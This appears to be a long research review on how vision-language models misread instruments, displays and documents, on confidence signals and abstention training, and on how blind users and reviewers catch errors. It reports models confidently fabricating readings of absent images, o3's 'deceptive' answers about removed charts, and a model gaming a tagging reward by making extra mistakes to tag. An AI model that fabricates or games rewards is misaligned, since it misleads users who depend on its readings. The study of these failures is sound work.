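Lengthening the hour hand did not solve the problem, however. With two long hands, each model was correct in 29 of 50 trials, partly because the hands now looked alike. When the blogger coloured the hands and told the models which was which, they almost stopped swapping them, and the scores rose to 43 for Sonnet and 38 for Opus. Most of the remaining errors were like reading 7:45 as 8:45. Reminding the models that the hour is the last numeral the hour hand has passed corrected several of these errors, but made both models read 1:15 as 12:15 in every trial. The 50 trials were ten clocks shown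 five times each, so they are better evidence that these separate faults exist than of how common they are.

Eye charts offer a related test because the viewer has to say which way each letter E faces. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), accuracy on identical charts ranged from 43% to 97% across models. When a model was wrong, it tended to give the same direction each time. Repeated answers from the same model agreed 96% to 100% of the time, so asking again would have exposed few of the errors.

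### Gauges, rulers and meters

In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 26 types of instrument. Their benchmark, MeasureBench, has 1,272 real images and 1,170 images of 39 computer-generated instruments at random readings. An answer is correct if it has the right unit and falls within an interval set for that image, such as 62 to 66 psi on a pressure gauge. The low scores below are therefore not caused by requiring an exact match.

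| Model | Real images, all | Dials | Linear scales | Digital | Composite | Synthetic images, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 31.5% | 21.9% | 80.2% | 3.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22.6% | 23.5% | 15.2% | 64.6% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.0% | 20.8% | 16.9% | 70.8% | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 18.3% | 15.2% | 66.7% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.3% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 38.5% | 0% | 13.3% |
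| Grok 4 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 24.0% | 0% | 6.2% |

Every model failed on composite instruments, such as water meters that combine a row of digits with small dials. Dials with one needle and few marks, such as speedometers, were easier to read than clocks. The models rarely got the unit wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro named it correctly on 96.2% of the real images but got the value right on only 30.7%.

The models usually knew the procedure. They identified the instrument, found the scale and then went wrong on a detail:

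- They placed the pointer one mark too far left or right, reading 4.4 amperes instead of 4.5.
- They miscounted the small marks between two numbers.
- They read the wrong edge of the curved surface of a liquid.

Some errors were larger, as when GPT-5 read 20 amperes as 26. Models also got some readings right by luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, miscounted the marks on a measuring cylinder, then made a second mistake that cancelled the first.

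The models also showed a bias from training towards 10:10, the time watches often show in advertisements. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave that time for 73% of the real clock images and GPT-5 for 20%, although Lin and colleagues had avoided collecting clocks that showed it.

Step-by-step instructions raised accuracy on real images by at most 1.6 points in the three models tested, and reasoning modes made little difference. Training on synthetic images helped more. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on 3,900 of them, with a reward for each correct reading, its score rose from 10.9% to 35.2% on synthetic images but only from 14.6% to 19.7% on real ones. Older software made specifically for gauges is not an easy substitute, since one such system read only 8.5% of the real dials correctly because it had learned the particular gauges in its training images.

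*InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes blurred and obstructed photographs, which Lin and colleagues removed but an inspector can't avoid. Its 2,922 tasks come from industrial monitoring and include oil-temperature gauges, leakage-current meters and scenes with several instruments. The best of 24 general-purpose models got both value and unit right on 25.7% of the tasks, even when the researchers counted each model's best result from five runs. When asked for the oil level in a gauge, many models returned stray text such as "STOP".

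Shen and colleagues traced 37.1% of the wrong values to several disturbances at once, 20.7% to an oblique camera angle and 18.3% to partial obstruction. These shares partly reflect how often each condition occurred in the photographs, so they don't show how much moving the camera would help.

### Robots and moving needles

Google reports far better results for a model made for robots. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) gives the new model a success rate of 86% on the company's own instrument-reading test, compared with 67% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 23% for the previous version. The new model's rate rises to 93% when it can zoom in on the gauge, mark points on it and run code to calculate the proportions. These tools do much of the estimating of angles and mapping them to the scale, which is where general-purpose models tend to fail.

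The announcement gives neither the number of images nor the permitted error, so the 93% can't be compared directly with the scores on MeasureBench or *InSituMeasure*. At that rate, a robot that reads 100 gauges would misread about seven. Boston Dynamics has integrated Google's model into its inspection robot Spot, according to Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot*.

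Moving pointers add another difficulty. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested two GPT-5 models and two Gemini 3 models on 54 videos of a dial, a linear scale and a Vernier scale (which uses a second, sliding scale for fine readings). To pass, a model needed a normalised mean error of at most 5% and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true movement. Only GPT-5.4 passed, and only on the linear scale when the pointer moved steadily in one direction. In many outputs, the reading stayed the same while the pointer moved, then jumped. All four models read the digital timer in the same videos almost perfectly.

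### Digital and medical displays

Reading a digital display is a form of reading text, but glare, blur and missing context still cause errors. Many home blood-pressure and glucose meters form each digit from seven segments, so losing one segment can make an 8 look like a 0, a 6 or a 9.

In *CAD2DMD-SET*, Valente, Dehban and Ventura (2025) collected 1,000 real photographs of digital measuring devices. One model mistook a multimeter showing 0.022 V for a clock showing 00:22. After fine-tuning on synthetic images, it recognised the multimeter and read the digits correctly but gave the wrong unit, reporting 0.022 A. The benchmark scores answers by how closely their characters match the truth, so "0.022 A" counts as about 86% right. Scoring by the size of the error wouldn't work here either, because volts and amperes measure different things, so the unit needs to be checked separately.

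The strongest results on medical displays come from dedicated systems that first locate each number and then read it. *A Hierarchical Computer Vision Pipeline for Physiological Data Extraction from Bedside Monitors* (Chau, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports over 98.9% accuracy for heart rate, oxygen saturation and arterial blood pressure, using images from open collections and Vietnamese intensive care units.

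Strom, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Optical Character Recognition of Home Blood Pressure Measurements, a Randomized Trial*, tested their OCR system on photographs that patients took at home. In development, it had made no errors on acceptable images. In the trial, patients sent 510 files. Six would not open, and the system rejected 90 as too poor. It misread 7 of the remaining 414, giving a coverage of 81% and a selective risk of 1.7%. They also report that a general-purpose model, ChatGPT 4-turbo, could read all but one of the rejected photographs that the paper prints as examples. They did not test it on the full set, so its error rate on such photographs is unknown.

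## Why do models invent a reading, and does their confidence reveal it?

The usual explanation for where invented text comes from is that the decoder fills in what such documents normally contain when the image gives it little to go on. The usual explanation for why the model outputs that text instead of declining is that training rewarded correct answers and gave nothing for abstaining. These explanations can both be true. A sharper photograph helps with missing visual information, but teaching the model to decline needs a different training reward.

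### Expectation in place of evidence

A simplified model shows how expectation takes over. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reading depends on how well it fits the marks and on how likely it was beforehand:

P(reading | image, context) ∝ P(image | reading) × P(reading | context).

Suppose a smeared digit fits a 1 and a 2 equally well, and the drug comes as 100 mg nine times as often as 200 mg. The first factor, fit to the image, is then the same for both readings, so the 90% probability of "100 mg" comes entirely from the second, knowledge about the drug. A VLM doesn't compute this formula explicitly, but its next-token probabilities combine the same two factors.

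Models invent readings more easily when the visual signal is weak, but they can also do so when it is clear. Lee and colleagues showed this with scrambled words printed on clean pages.

In the extreme case, a model describes an image it was never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without one. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, they tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage.

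Some of the questions were reading tasks. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342". Asked to transcribe a handwritten note, it produced a reminder to check the expiry date on the milk, while another Gemini model produced an anguished apology. One setting of the same model identified a newspaper's language as Spanish and another identified it as Chinese, and each cited words from the page.

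Mirages became more frequent when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Consumer chat apps detected the missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that advantage. Automated systems face this risk in practice, because a failed upload can leave such a line in a request that has no image.

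The mirage rate may be somewhat too high because GPT-5 judged the responses, and any response that mentioned neither a missing image nor uncertainty counted as a mirage, even a general remark. The experiment doesn't measure how often models ignore an image they are given. Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that models never use images, and they hypothesize that mirages occur because training lets models rely on language as a shortcut.

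In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour with the image present. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and genuine if the model instead reported that it couldn't answer. A simple classifier that used only the model's internal activity told matched pairs of these responses apart 72% of the time in one model and 61% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal appeared in the language model's layers but not in the encoder or the connector, which fits the idea that the decoder is the source.

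The labels are imperfect, however, because a model can read an image correctly and still give the answer it would have guessed. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that some mirages come straight from patterns in the question and others from an internal representation of an image that was never there. They leave the causal test to future work.

Mirages also inflate benchmark scores. Without the images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six visual benchmarks. Some of that is luck, since random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right. Transcription tests are less vulnerable, because a model can't guess an account number from the wording of the question.

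### Rewards for guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains the incentive. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. A model that has a chance *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. If an error costs *c* points, guessing is worth

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

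OpenAI tested two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without images. The o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

OpenAI also tested models with missing images by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanied the model, OpenAI classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of the launch announcement, reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time.

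Before that test, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for reporting that it could not do the task. Better vision can't help a model read a missing chart, so the drop from 87% to 9% is good evidence that rewards matter. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

The lesson also seems to carry over poorly, so a model that has learned to notice a missing chart may still guess at a blurred digit. In the tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5 still wrote a normal report on a chest X-ray that was never attached. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline, gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the time, only a little more than o3's 44%.

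Models may also invent readings because they follow instructions strictly. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models cope better with ambiguous images, but that their tendency to follow instructions strictly often makes them hallucinate. For example, an instruction to enter the expiry date assumes that there is a legible date.

### Four signals of confidence

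If a model can't be relied on to decline, a system could use a separate confidence score to decide which readings to release. Four kinds of score are in common use, and each misses a different kind of error.

Token probability is the model's own probability for the text it generated. A common version takes the geometric mean over the *n* tokens of the answer, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*:

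score = exp((1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

Averaging across tokens can hide a low probability on the one digit that matters. If ten tokens each have a probability of 99% and the decisive digit has 50%, the score is still 93%. Using the lowest probability instead would fix this, but it wouldn't help with the smeared 100 mg label, where expectation alone makes the digit probable.

Stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. It is the only one of the four that always works through an ordinary chat window. But the answer is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it reflects the state of the image.

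Self-consistency measures how similar a model's answers are when it reads the same image several times. It exposes guesses that change from run to run, but not repeated errors such as Mistral OCR's "Portuguese". If a model gives the same wrong reading 98% of the time, five samples will all agree on it in about 90% of cases (0.98⁵). The error then looks more trustworthy than a reading that varies between two digits because the model is uncertain.

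Comparing different models helps if they make different mistakes. *Consensus Entropy (2025)* uses agreement between several VLMs to check OCR output, on the premise that models converge on correct readings but make different errors. The invented notes and newspapers support that premise. Relying on it is risky, though, because both Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-5 were biased toward 10:10 in the clock tests, and two models with the same bias can agree on the same wrong time.

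A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from a model's internal activity. It doesn't depend on variation between answers, so it could in principle catch an error that the model repeats. It will miss the error if the misreading leaves the same internal traces as a correct reading. A probe also needs labelled examples of errors and access to the model's internals, which buyers of commercial models usually lack.

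### How well the signals work

*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared these signals on questions about text in images and videos. Its best probe design trains one classifier per layer and takes a majority vote among the best five. The paper also tested an instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, and a VLM trained to judge whether an answer is correct.

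They report rates, but we can calculate the counts from them. If *E* is the share of correct releases minus the share of wrong ones, and *R* is the accuracy of released answers, then coverage is *E*/(2*R* − 1). The table applies this to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OCRBench v2, a broad set of text-reading questions. The model got about 44% of them right. The counts are approximate, partly because some answers earned partial credit.

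| Signal, per 1,000 questions | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 1,000 | 580 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 290 | 130 | 280 |
| Token probability | 230 | 60 | 270 |
| Agreement of five samples | 160 | 20 | 300 |
| Trained VLM judge | 410 | 100 | 130 |
| Probes of internal activity | 410 | 90 | 120 |

The instruction allowing the model to abstain had practically no effect, since the model almost never abstained. Anyone relying on such an instruction should first check that it changes the model's behavior. Stated confidence was the weakest of the four signals, with 44% of the released answers wrong.

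Agreement between samples gave the lowest selective risk, about 13%, but withheld two thirds of the right answers. The probes withheld only about a quarter of the right answers, with a selective risk of 22%. These figures don't settle which signal is better, because each operates at a different coverage. A fair comparison would measure both signals' errors at the same coverage, say 40%. None of the error rates is close to what a pharmacist would accept for doses, although a low rate is hard to reach with a model that starts at 44% accuracy.

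Yao and colleagues summarise performance as abstention accuracy, the share of items on which the system rightly answers or abstains. The probes score 79% here, but a system that refused every question would score 56%.

Probes also lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar material. Probes trained on Qwen's answers about charts, maps and web pages made the right decision 76% of the time on similar images, but only 54% on average on the other three datasets. Agreement between samples, which needs no training beyond setting a threshold, was right 68% of the time on those datasets. When trained on the more varied OCRBench v2 questions, Qwen's probes did slightly better than agreement, at 67% to 63%. With the other model, Gemma 3 12B, agreement transferred better than these probes in every case.

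Yao and colleagues got a more encouraging result in four artificial tests, in which they covered text, added noise, asked about text that wasn't there, or began the model's answer with a phrase of doubt. Probes trained on ordinary images averaged 82.5% abstention accuracy. That average may overstate how well the probes work, because when the text is covered, nearly every answer is wrong and refusing every question would also score well.

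### KIE-HVQA and the reward for leaving a gap

Developers can train the model to mark what it can't read, rather than adding a signal afterwards. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested financial documents, built the KIE-HVQA benchmark for this purpose. It has 2,000 training samples and 400 test items. The material, which includes invoices and prescriptions, comes from existing collections of documents and receipts and from 200 artificial templates of identity cards and other documents with fictional details. The researchers blurred or covered characters in the answers, so they knew both the original text and where the damage was.

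The model has to treat each character according to its condition:

- It transcribes a clear character as usual.
- It transcribes a damaged but recognisable character and marks it as partly obscured.
- It leaves a space for an unrecognisable character.

For example, one nutrition label in the study had a covered digit. The correct answer was "5", then a gap, then ".1g", but Qwen2-VL-7B answered "54.1g".

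To decide which damaged characters were still visible, He, Zhang and colleagues showed each one separately to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, two models they also tested. A human expert settled disagreements. This makes large-scale labelling possible, but if both models wrongly judged a character visible, no person would check it.

KIE-HVQA scores three strings: the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final reading. The score for each is its similarity to the correct string,

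similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string.

The training reward is a weighted sum of the same three scores. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples that reason about damaged text. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final reading | Average |
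|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-38B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.6% | 32.8% | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 33.7% | 26.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.8% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| Trained 7B model, examples only | 49.7% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| Trained 7B model, with reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

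The trained model beat GPT-4o by 28 points, partly because of the reward for unclear characters. When the researchers rewarded only clear characters, the score on unclear ones fell from 61.3% to 44.2%. Training hardly affected ordinary reading. On three standard OCR tests, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original.

The 28 points probably overstate the gain in honesty. GPT-4o scored only 22.8%, but it can read clear print far better than that, so much of the shortfall probably comes from an answer format that was unfamiliar to it and that the trained model had practised. The gain over the original 7B model is also uncertain, because the results list identical figures for that model and the 72B version, which looks like a copying error.

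Like CER, the "hallucination-free accuracy" used by He, Zhang and colleagues weighs every error equally, so an invented digit in an account number counts the same as an unnecessary gap in its place. But an accounts department can fill a gap by checking the invoice, while an invented digit can send the payment to the wrong account. Counting invented characters and unnecessary gaps separately would show whether a model invents less only because it leaves out more text it could have read.

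### Tagging doubtful words

*Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which the model transcribes everything but tags the passages it predicts are unreliable. The paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, also introduces Blur-OCR, a benchmark of degraded documents. The tags reached an F1 score of 0.685, which combines precision (the share of tagged words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that are tagged).

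Paper Notes' summary of the work, which has the same title, describes the training. Guan and colleagues first ran an existing model on damaged images and compared its output with the true text. They put tags around its mistakes and used the result as training examples. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that is essentially

reward = (1 − *e*) + λ*e*F,

where *e* is the error rate and F is the quality of the tagging. The weight λ has to stay below 1, so that even a perfectly tagged error costs something. With λ = 1, the model learned to make extra mistakes in order to tag them. Its tagging score rose to 0.811, while its word accuracy fell to 76.7%, from 83.9% with λ = 0.9.

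Only 62% of the wrong words had a tag, according to Paper Notes. Combined with the F1 score, that implies a precision of about 77%. In 1,000 words, the model would make roughly 160 errors and tag 100 of them, along with about 30 correct words. A reader who checked all 130 tagged words would still miss 60 errors, so about 7% of the untagged words would be wrong. Few of the checks would be needless, but the remaining errors would be in text that appears to have been checked.

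The alternatives did worse on the same test. Token-level uncertainty from the untrained model reached an F1 of 0.41, disagreement among five models reached 0.49, and Claude Opus 4, the best of three general-purpose commercial models, reached 0.21. All three commercial models now have successors.

The tags also mean something different from the gaps in KIE-HVQA. Guan and colleagues want a tag only where the transcription is likely to be wrong, so a blurred word that the model correctly infers from the sentence needs none. KIE-HVQA requires a gap wherever the characters are unrecognisable, even if context would reveal them. Tagging by likely error suits a searchable archive of novels, and the Blur-OCR pages come from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. An auditor or a pharmacist needs the stricter rule, because they have to know when a dose was guessed rather than read, even if the guess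 is correct.

### What training has achieved

Training has clearly made models abstain more, and it can do so without harming ordinary reading. It works best on the kind of gap the developers trained for. It can also fail outright. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to end each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". On one dataset, the model then ended nearly every answer with "I am sure", and 56% of those answers were wrong.

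Needless abstention loses about 4% of correct words with the tags, about a quarter of correct answers with the probes, and two thirds with repeated sampling. These figures come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The headline scores for the missing-chart test and KIE-HVQA don't measure needless abstention, since a model that refused every question about a chart would get a perfect deception rate of 0%.

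*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled? (2026)* describes a test that would expose a model that refuses whenever a label is blurred. The test blurs some labels in scientific figures that can't be worked out from the rest of the figure, so a truthful model should decline to read them. It also blurs labels that a viewer can still work out, for instance from the colour in a legend, and a model that always refuses fails on these.

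A stricter threshold can reduce the errors among released readings, and under some assumptions it can come with a statistical guarantee, but it can't separate right from wrong readings that have the same score. A confident, repeated misreading is therefore the hardest case for all of these methods. To measure how well they handle it, evaluators would have to collect the errors that a model makes in every run and report how many of them each signal catches.

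## What happens when people rely on these readings, and do they catch the errors?

Confidence scores miss many misreadings, so the people who use the output have to catch the rest. Blind users usually can't compare a reading with the image. In the largest experiment, sighted reviewers approved about one in five misread figures even though the correct figure was on the same screen.

### Two weeks with a reading app

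*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of everyday use. In late 2024, 13 blind people and 7 with low vision each used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app described each photo in one sentence, and users could then ask questions about it. The participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions. The researchers judged that 549 of the questions could be answered from the photo, and they graded the app's replies.

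| Reply | All 549 questions | 156 questions about text and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Wholly or partly false | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Declined | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| No reply, or beside the point | 4.0% | 6.4% |

Those figures are shares of questions asked. Of the answers about text that the app gave, 54 of 118 (46%) contained something false. The errors included wrong addresses, cooking times and medicine doses, such as 100 mg confused with 200 mg. The one-sentence descriptions had no false detail 92% of the time, so a user would often hear an accurate description just before a wrong number.

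When the app declined to read text, it was mostly because it classed the text as sensitive. It did this inconsistently, withholding one participant's letter but reading out another's salary details. When text was illegible, the app should have declined but gave a confident answer instead.

Participants still rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trust, between "somewhat trustworthy" and "trustworthy". Only 26 of the 446 rated entries scored below 3. Low scores typically came from people who could check the answer at once. One asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, and the app said no, but a friend nearby could see it. Another participant gradually stopped cross-checking as the app kept giving accurate answers.

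The trust score covers the whole exchange, including the usually accurate description, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't report trust separately for entries with false answers, so the score doesn't show that people believed the wrong doses. Reading tasks received more low ratings than other tasks, so users noticed at least some of the problems.

GPT-4o, the model used, has since had several successors. The sample was small, with 20 participants who all already used such apps, and some contributed far more entries than others. The researchers told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, so the study may understate how much people rely on such tools. The error rates exclude the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photo, where fabricated readings are most likely.

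### Poor photographs

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who regularly use AI to describe images. When reading a medicine label, 39 always or mostly relied on AI alone, although several of the tools warn against this. More than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Yet 46 of the 86 said they tended to prefer human help when safety mattered most.

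Privacy and effort help explain the gap. Many respondents found it embarrassing to show personal products to a stranger. They typically needed two or three photos and two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and a second opinion would add to that.

The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. A description counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. Garg and colleagues break the results down by what was wrong with the photo:

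| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.4% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 36.4% |
| Product partly out of frame only | 250 | 84.0% | 76.0% | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.7% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
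| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 63.6% | 26.5% | 16.7% |
| Any fault | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 44.1% | 36.4% |

GPT-4.1's 25% failure rate on faulty photos includes omissions, such as a missing flavour, as well as fabricated readings. In one fabrication, Gemini described a blurred photo of a can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup, with a different brand and a picture of strawberries on the label. Guessing the likely text sometimes worked, as when GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly completed the cropped letters "Tid" as "Tide".

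The test was also easier than real life in that the researchers kept only photos that most sighted crowd workers had been able to describe, and dropped any product they couldn't identify themselves.

Blind users depend on the app to warn them about a blurred photo, which a sighted user could see as a reason to doubt the answer or take another picture. Respondents gave the apps middling ratings for these warnings. Only six of the 86 felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough. One complained that it isn't enough for an app to report a bad photo without explaining how to fix it.

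### How blind users check a reading

Blind people have developed ways to check AI output without sight. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about these methods in autumn 2023 (*Misfitting With AI*, 2024). Participants tested apps in cases where they already knew the answer, to learn which errors to expect. They felt packages and shook cans, since beans and tomatoes sound different. For important matters they asked a sighted person they trusted, and some ran the same document through a second app or an old portable scanner.

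Several also used the text to spot mistakes. One had heard web addresses end in "dot corn" so often that they automatically corrected it to "dot com". Another had never heard of "Heetos" and assumed the word was "Cheetos". Such errors sound wrong, but a VLM's silent corrections and fabricated readings do not, so this skill may become less useful as VLMs replace older software. All 26 interviewees used Seeing AI, which then relied on conventional recognition, and only seven used the newer Be My AI, which runs on an OpenAI model.

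Plausible errors caused more difficulty, even with the older tools. A participant's work document had the date "10/01", meaning 10 January, but the app announced a deadline of 1 October, and nothing in the spoken sentence sounded wrong. Be My AI named tequila brands on a bar's shelf, and the user caught the error only because they knew the bar didn't sell those brands. In an earlier experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants noticed only about half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even after repeated attempts.

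### Showing users where descriptions differ

Comparing apps by hand is slow, so *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a prototype that automates it. The prototype queries three models three times each and summarises where the nine descriptions agree and disagree. Fifteen blind participants looked for unreliable claims about nine images. Each participant saw three images with one description, three with a plain list of all nine descriptions, and three with the summary and a merged description.

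| In 45 trials per condition | One description | List of nine | Summary and merged description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims, including opinions, with the summary as with a single description. False alarms rose from 5 to 13 but fell from 22% to about 12% of the factual claims flagged.

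The size of the gain calls for some caution because part of it may come from the extra text. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and therefore more errors to find. The reported counts don't show what share of the errors people caught. Chen and colleagues also chose difficult images and asked participants to look for mistakes, which people rarely do when they want to know what is in a bottle.

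When several descriptions were available, inconsistencies between them prompted at least 94% of the flags. A mistake that all three models repeat would therefore probably go unnoticed, as with other checks based on agreement.

### Sighted reviewers

People tend to accept what a machine suggests, a habit known as automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied it by giving 2,784 online workers a task close to checking a VLM's output. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure attributed to an AI, and the worker decided whether it matched the table. The researchers had written these figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables.

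Performance depended heavily on the kind of error:

- Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip.
- They caught about 77% of the figures copied from the wrong cell, such as last year's column.
- They caught 31% of the figures that broke a rule about what counts as emissions, although the rules were printed on every screen.

Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help. People sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than enthusiasts did.

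Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As a result, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Review software that lets people approve with one click but makes them type to disagree therefore encourages approval.

The experiment has no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how much of the failure came from automation bias and how much from difficult tables. Four of the seven suggestions in the scored tables were wrong. A reviewer at a bank might see one error in a hundred, and the experiment doesn't test whether people stay attentive when errors are that rare.

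Professionals may be less prone to automation bias on tasks that fit their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks of this kind. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many of the other six used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome.

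AI assistance can also make reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that checks court files in cases where a creditor may win because the debtor never responded, and cites evidence for each finding. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and they took over 25% less time per requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. These suggestions came from a working tool, whereas Beck and colleagues' were deliberately wrong more than half the time. Both results can hold because help that is usually right can raise average accuracy even if people miss many of its mistakes.

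Reviewers may notice missing information more readily than incorrect information, according to research cited in *FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on extracting procedures from maintenance flowcharts. The paper therefore recommends systems that extract less but get more of it right. This supports leaving a doubtful dose blank, at least in a form where the empty box is visible. The support is weaker for running text, where nothing shows that an instruction such as "Do not crush" is missing.

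### What a review step achieves

Having a reviewer is poor evidence that a system is safe. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes counting four outcomes instead: machine errors the reviewer corrects, machine errors the reviewer accepts, correct values the reviewer changes, and doubtful cases passed on for a decision. It also recommends showing reviewers the relevant part of the image beside each value. The proposed method has not been tested, but the first three counts are enough to calculate how review changes the number of errors.

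Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of correct values that the reviewer spoils. If the reviewer decides every case, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

Suppose the machine gets 3% of fields wrong, about the rate of the best systems on the financial documents described earlier, and the reviewer corrects 82% of those errors. If the reviewer also makes 1% of the correct fields wrong, the final error rate is about 1.5%, and nearly two thirds of the remaining errors are the reviewer's. If the reviewer makes about 2.5% of the correct fields wrong, the review does not lower the error rate.

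When a task needs expertise, there is a real risk that people will reject a correct answer. One of the suggestions Beck and colleagues gave workers was correct, but seeing why required knowing two ways to account for electricity. Only 21% of the workers accepted it.

### How often people misread

A VLM often replaces a person who types in data, so that person's error rate is a natural baseline. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from medical studies published between 1978 and 2008. In single entry, one person types in a form's contents. In double entry, two people do so independently and a third resolves the differences.

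| Method | Pooled error rate per field | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.04% to 0.33% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.04% to 6.5% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 0.02% to 3.6% |
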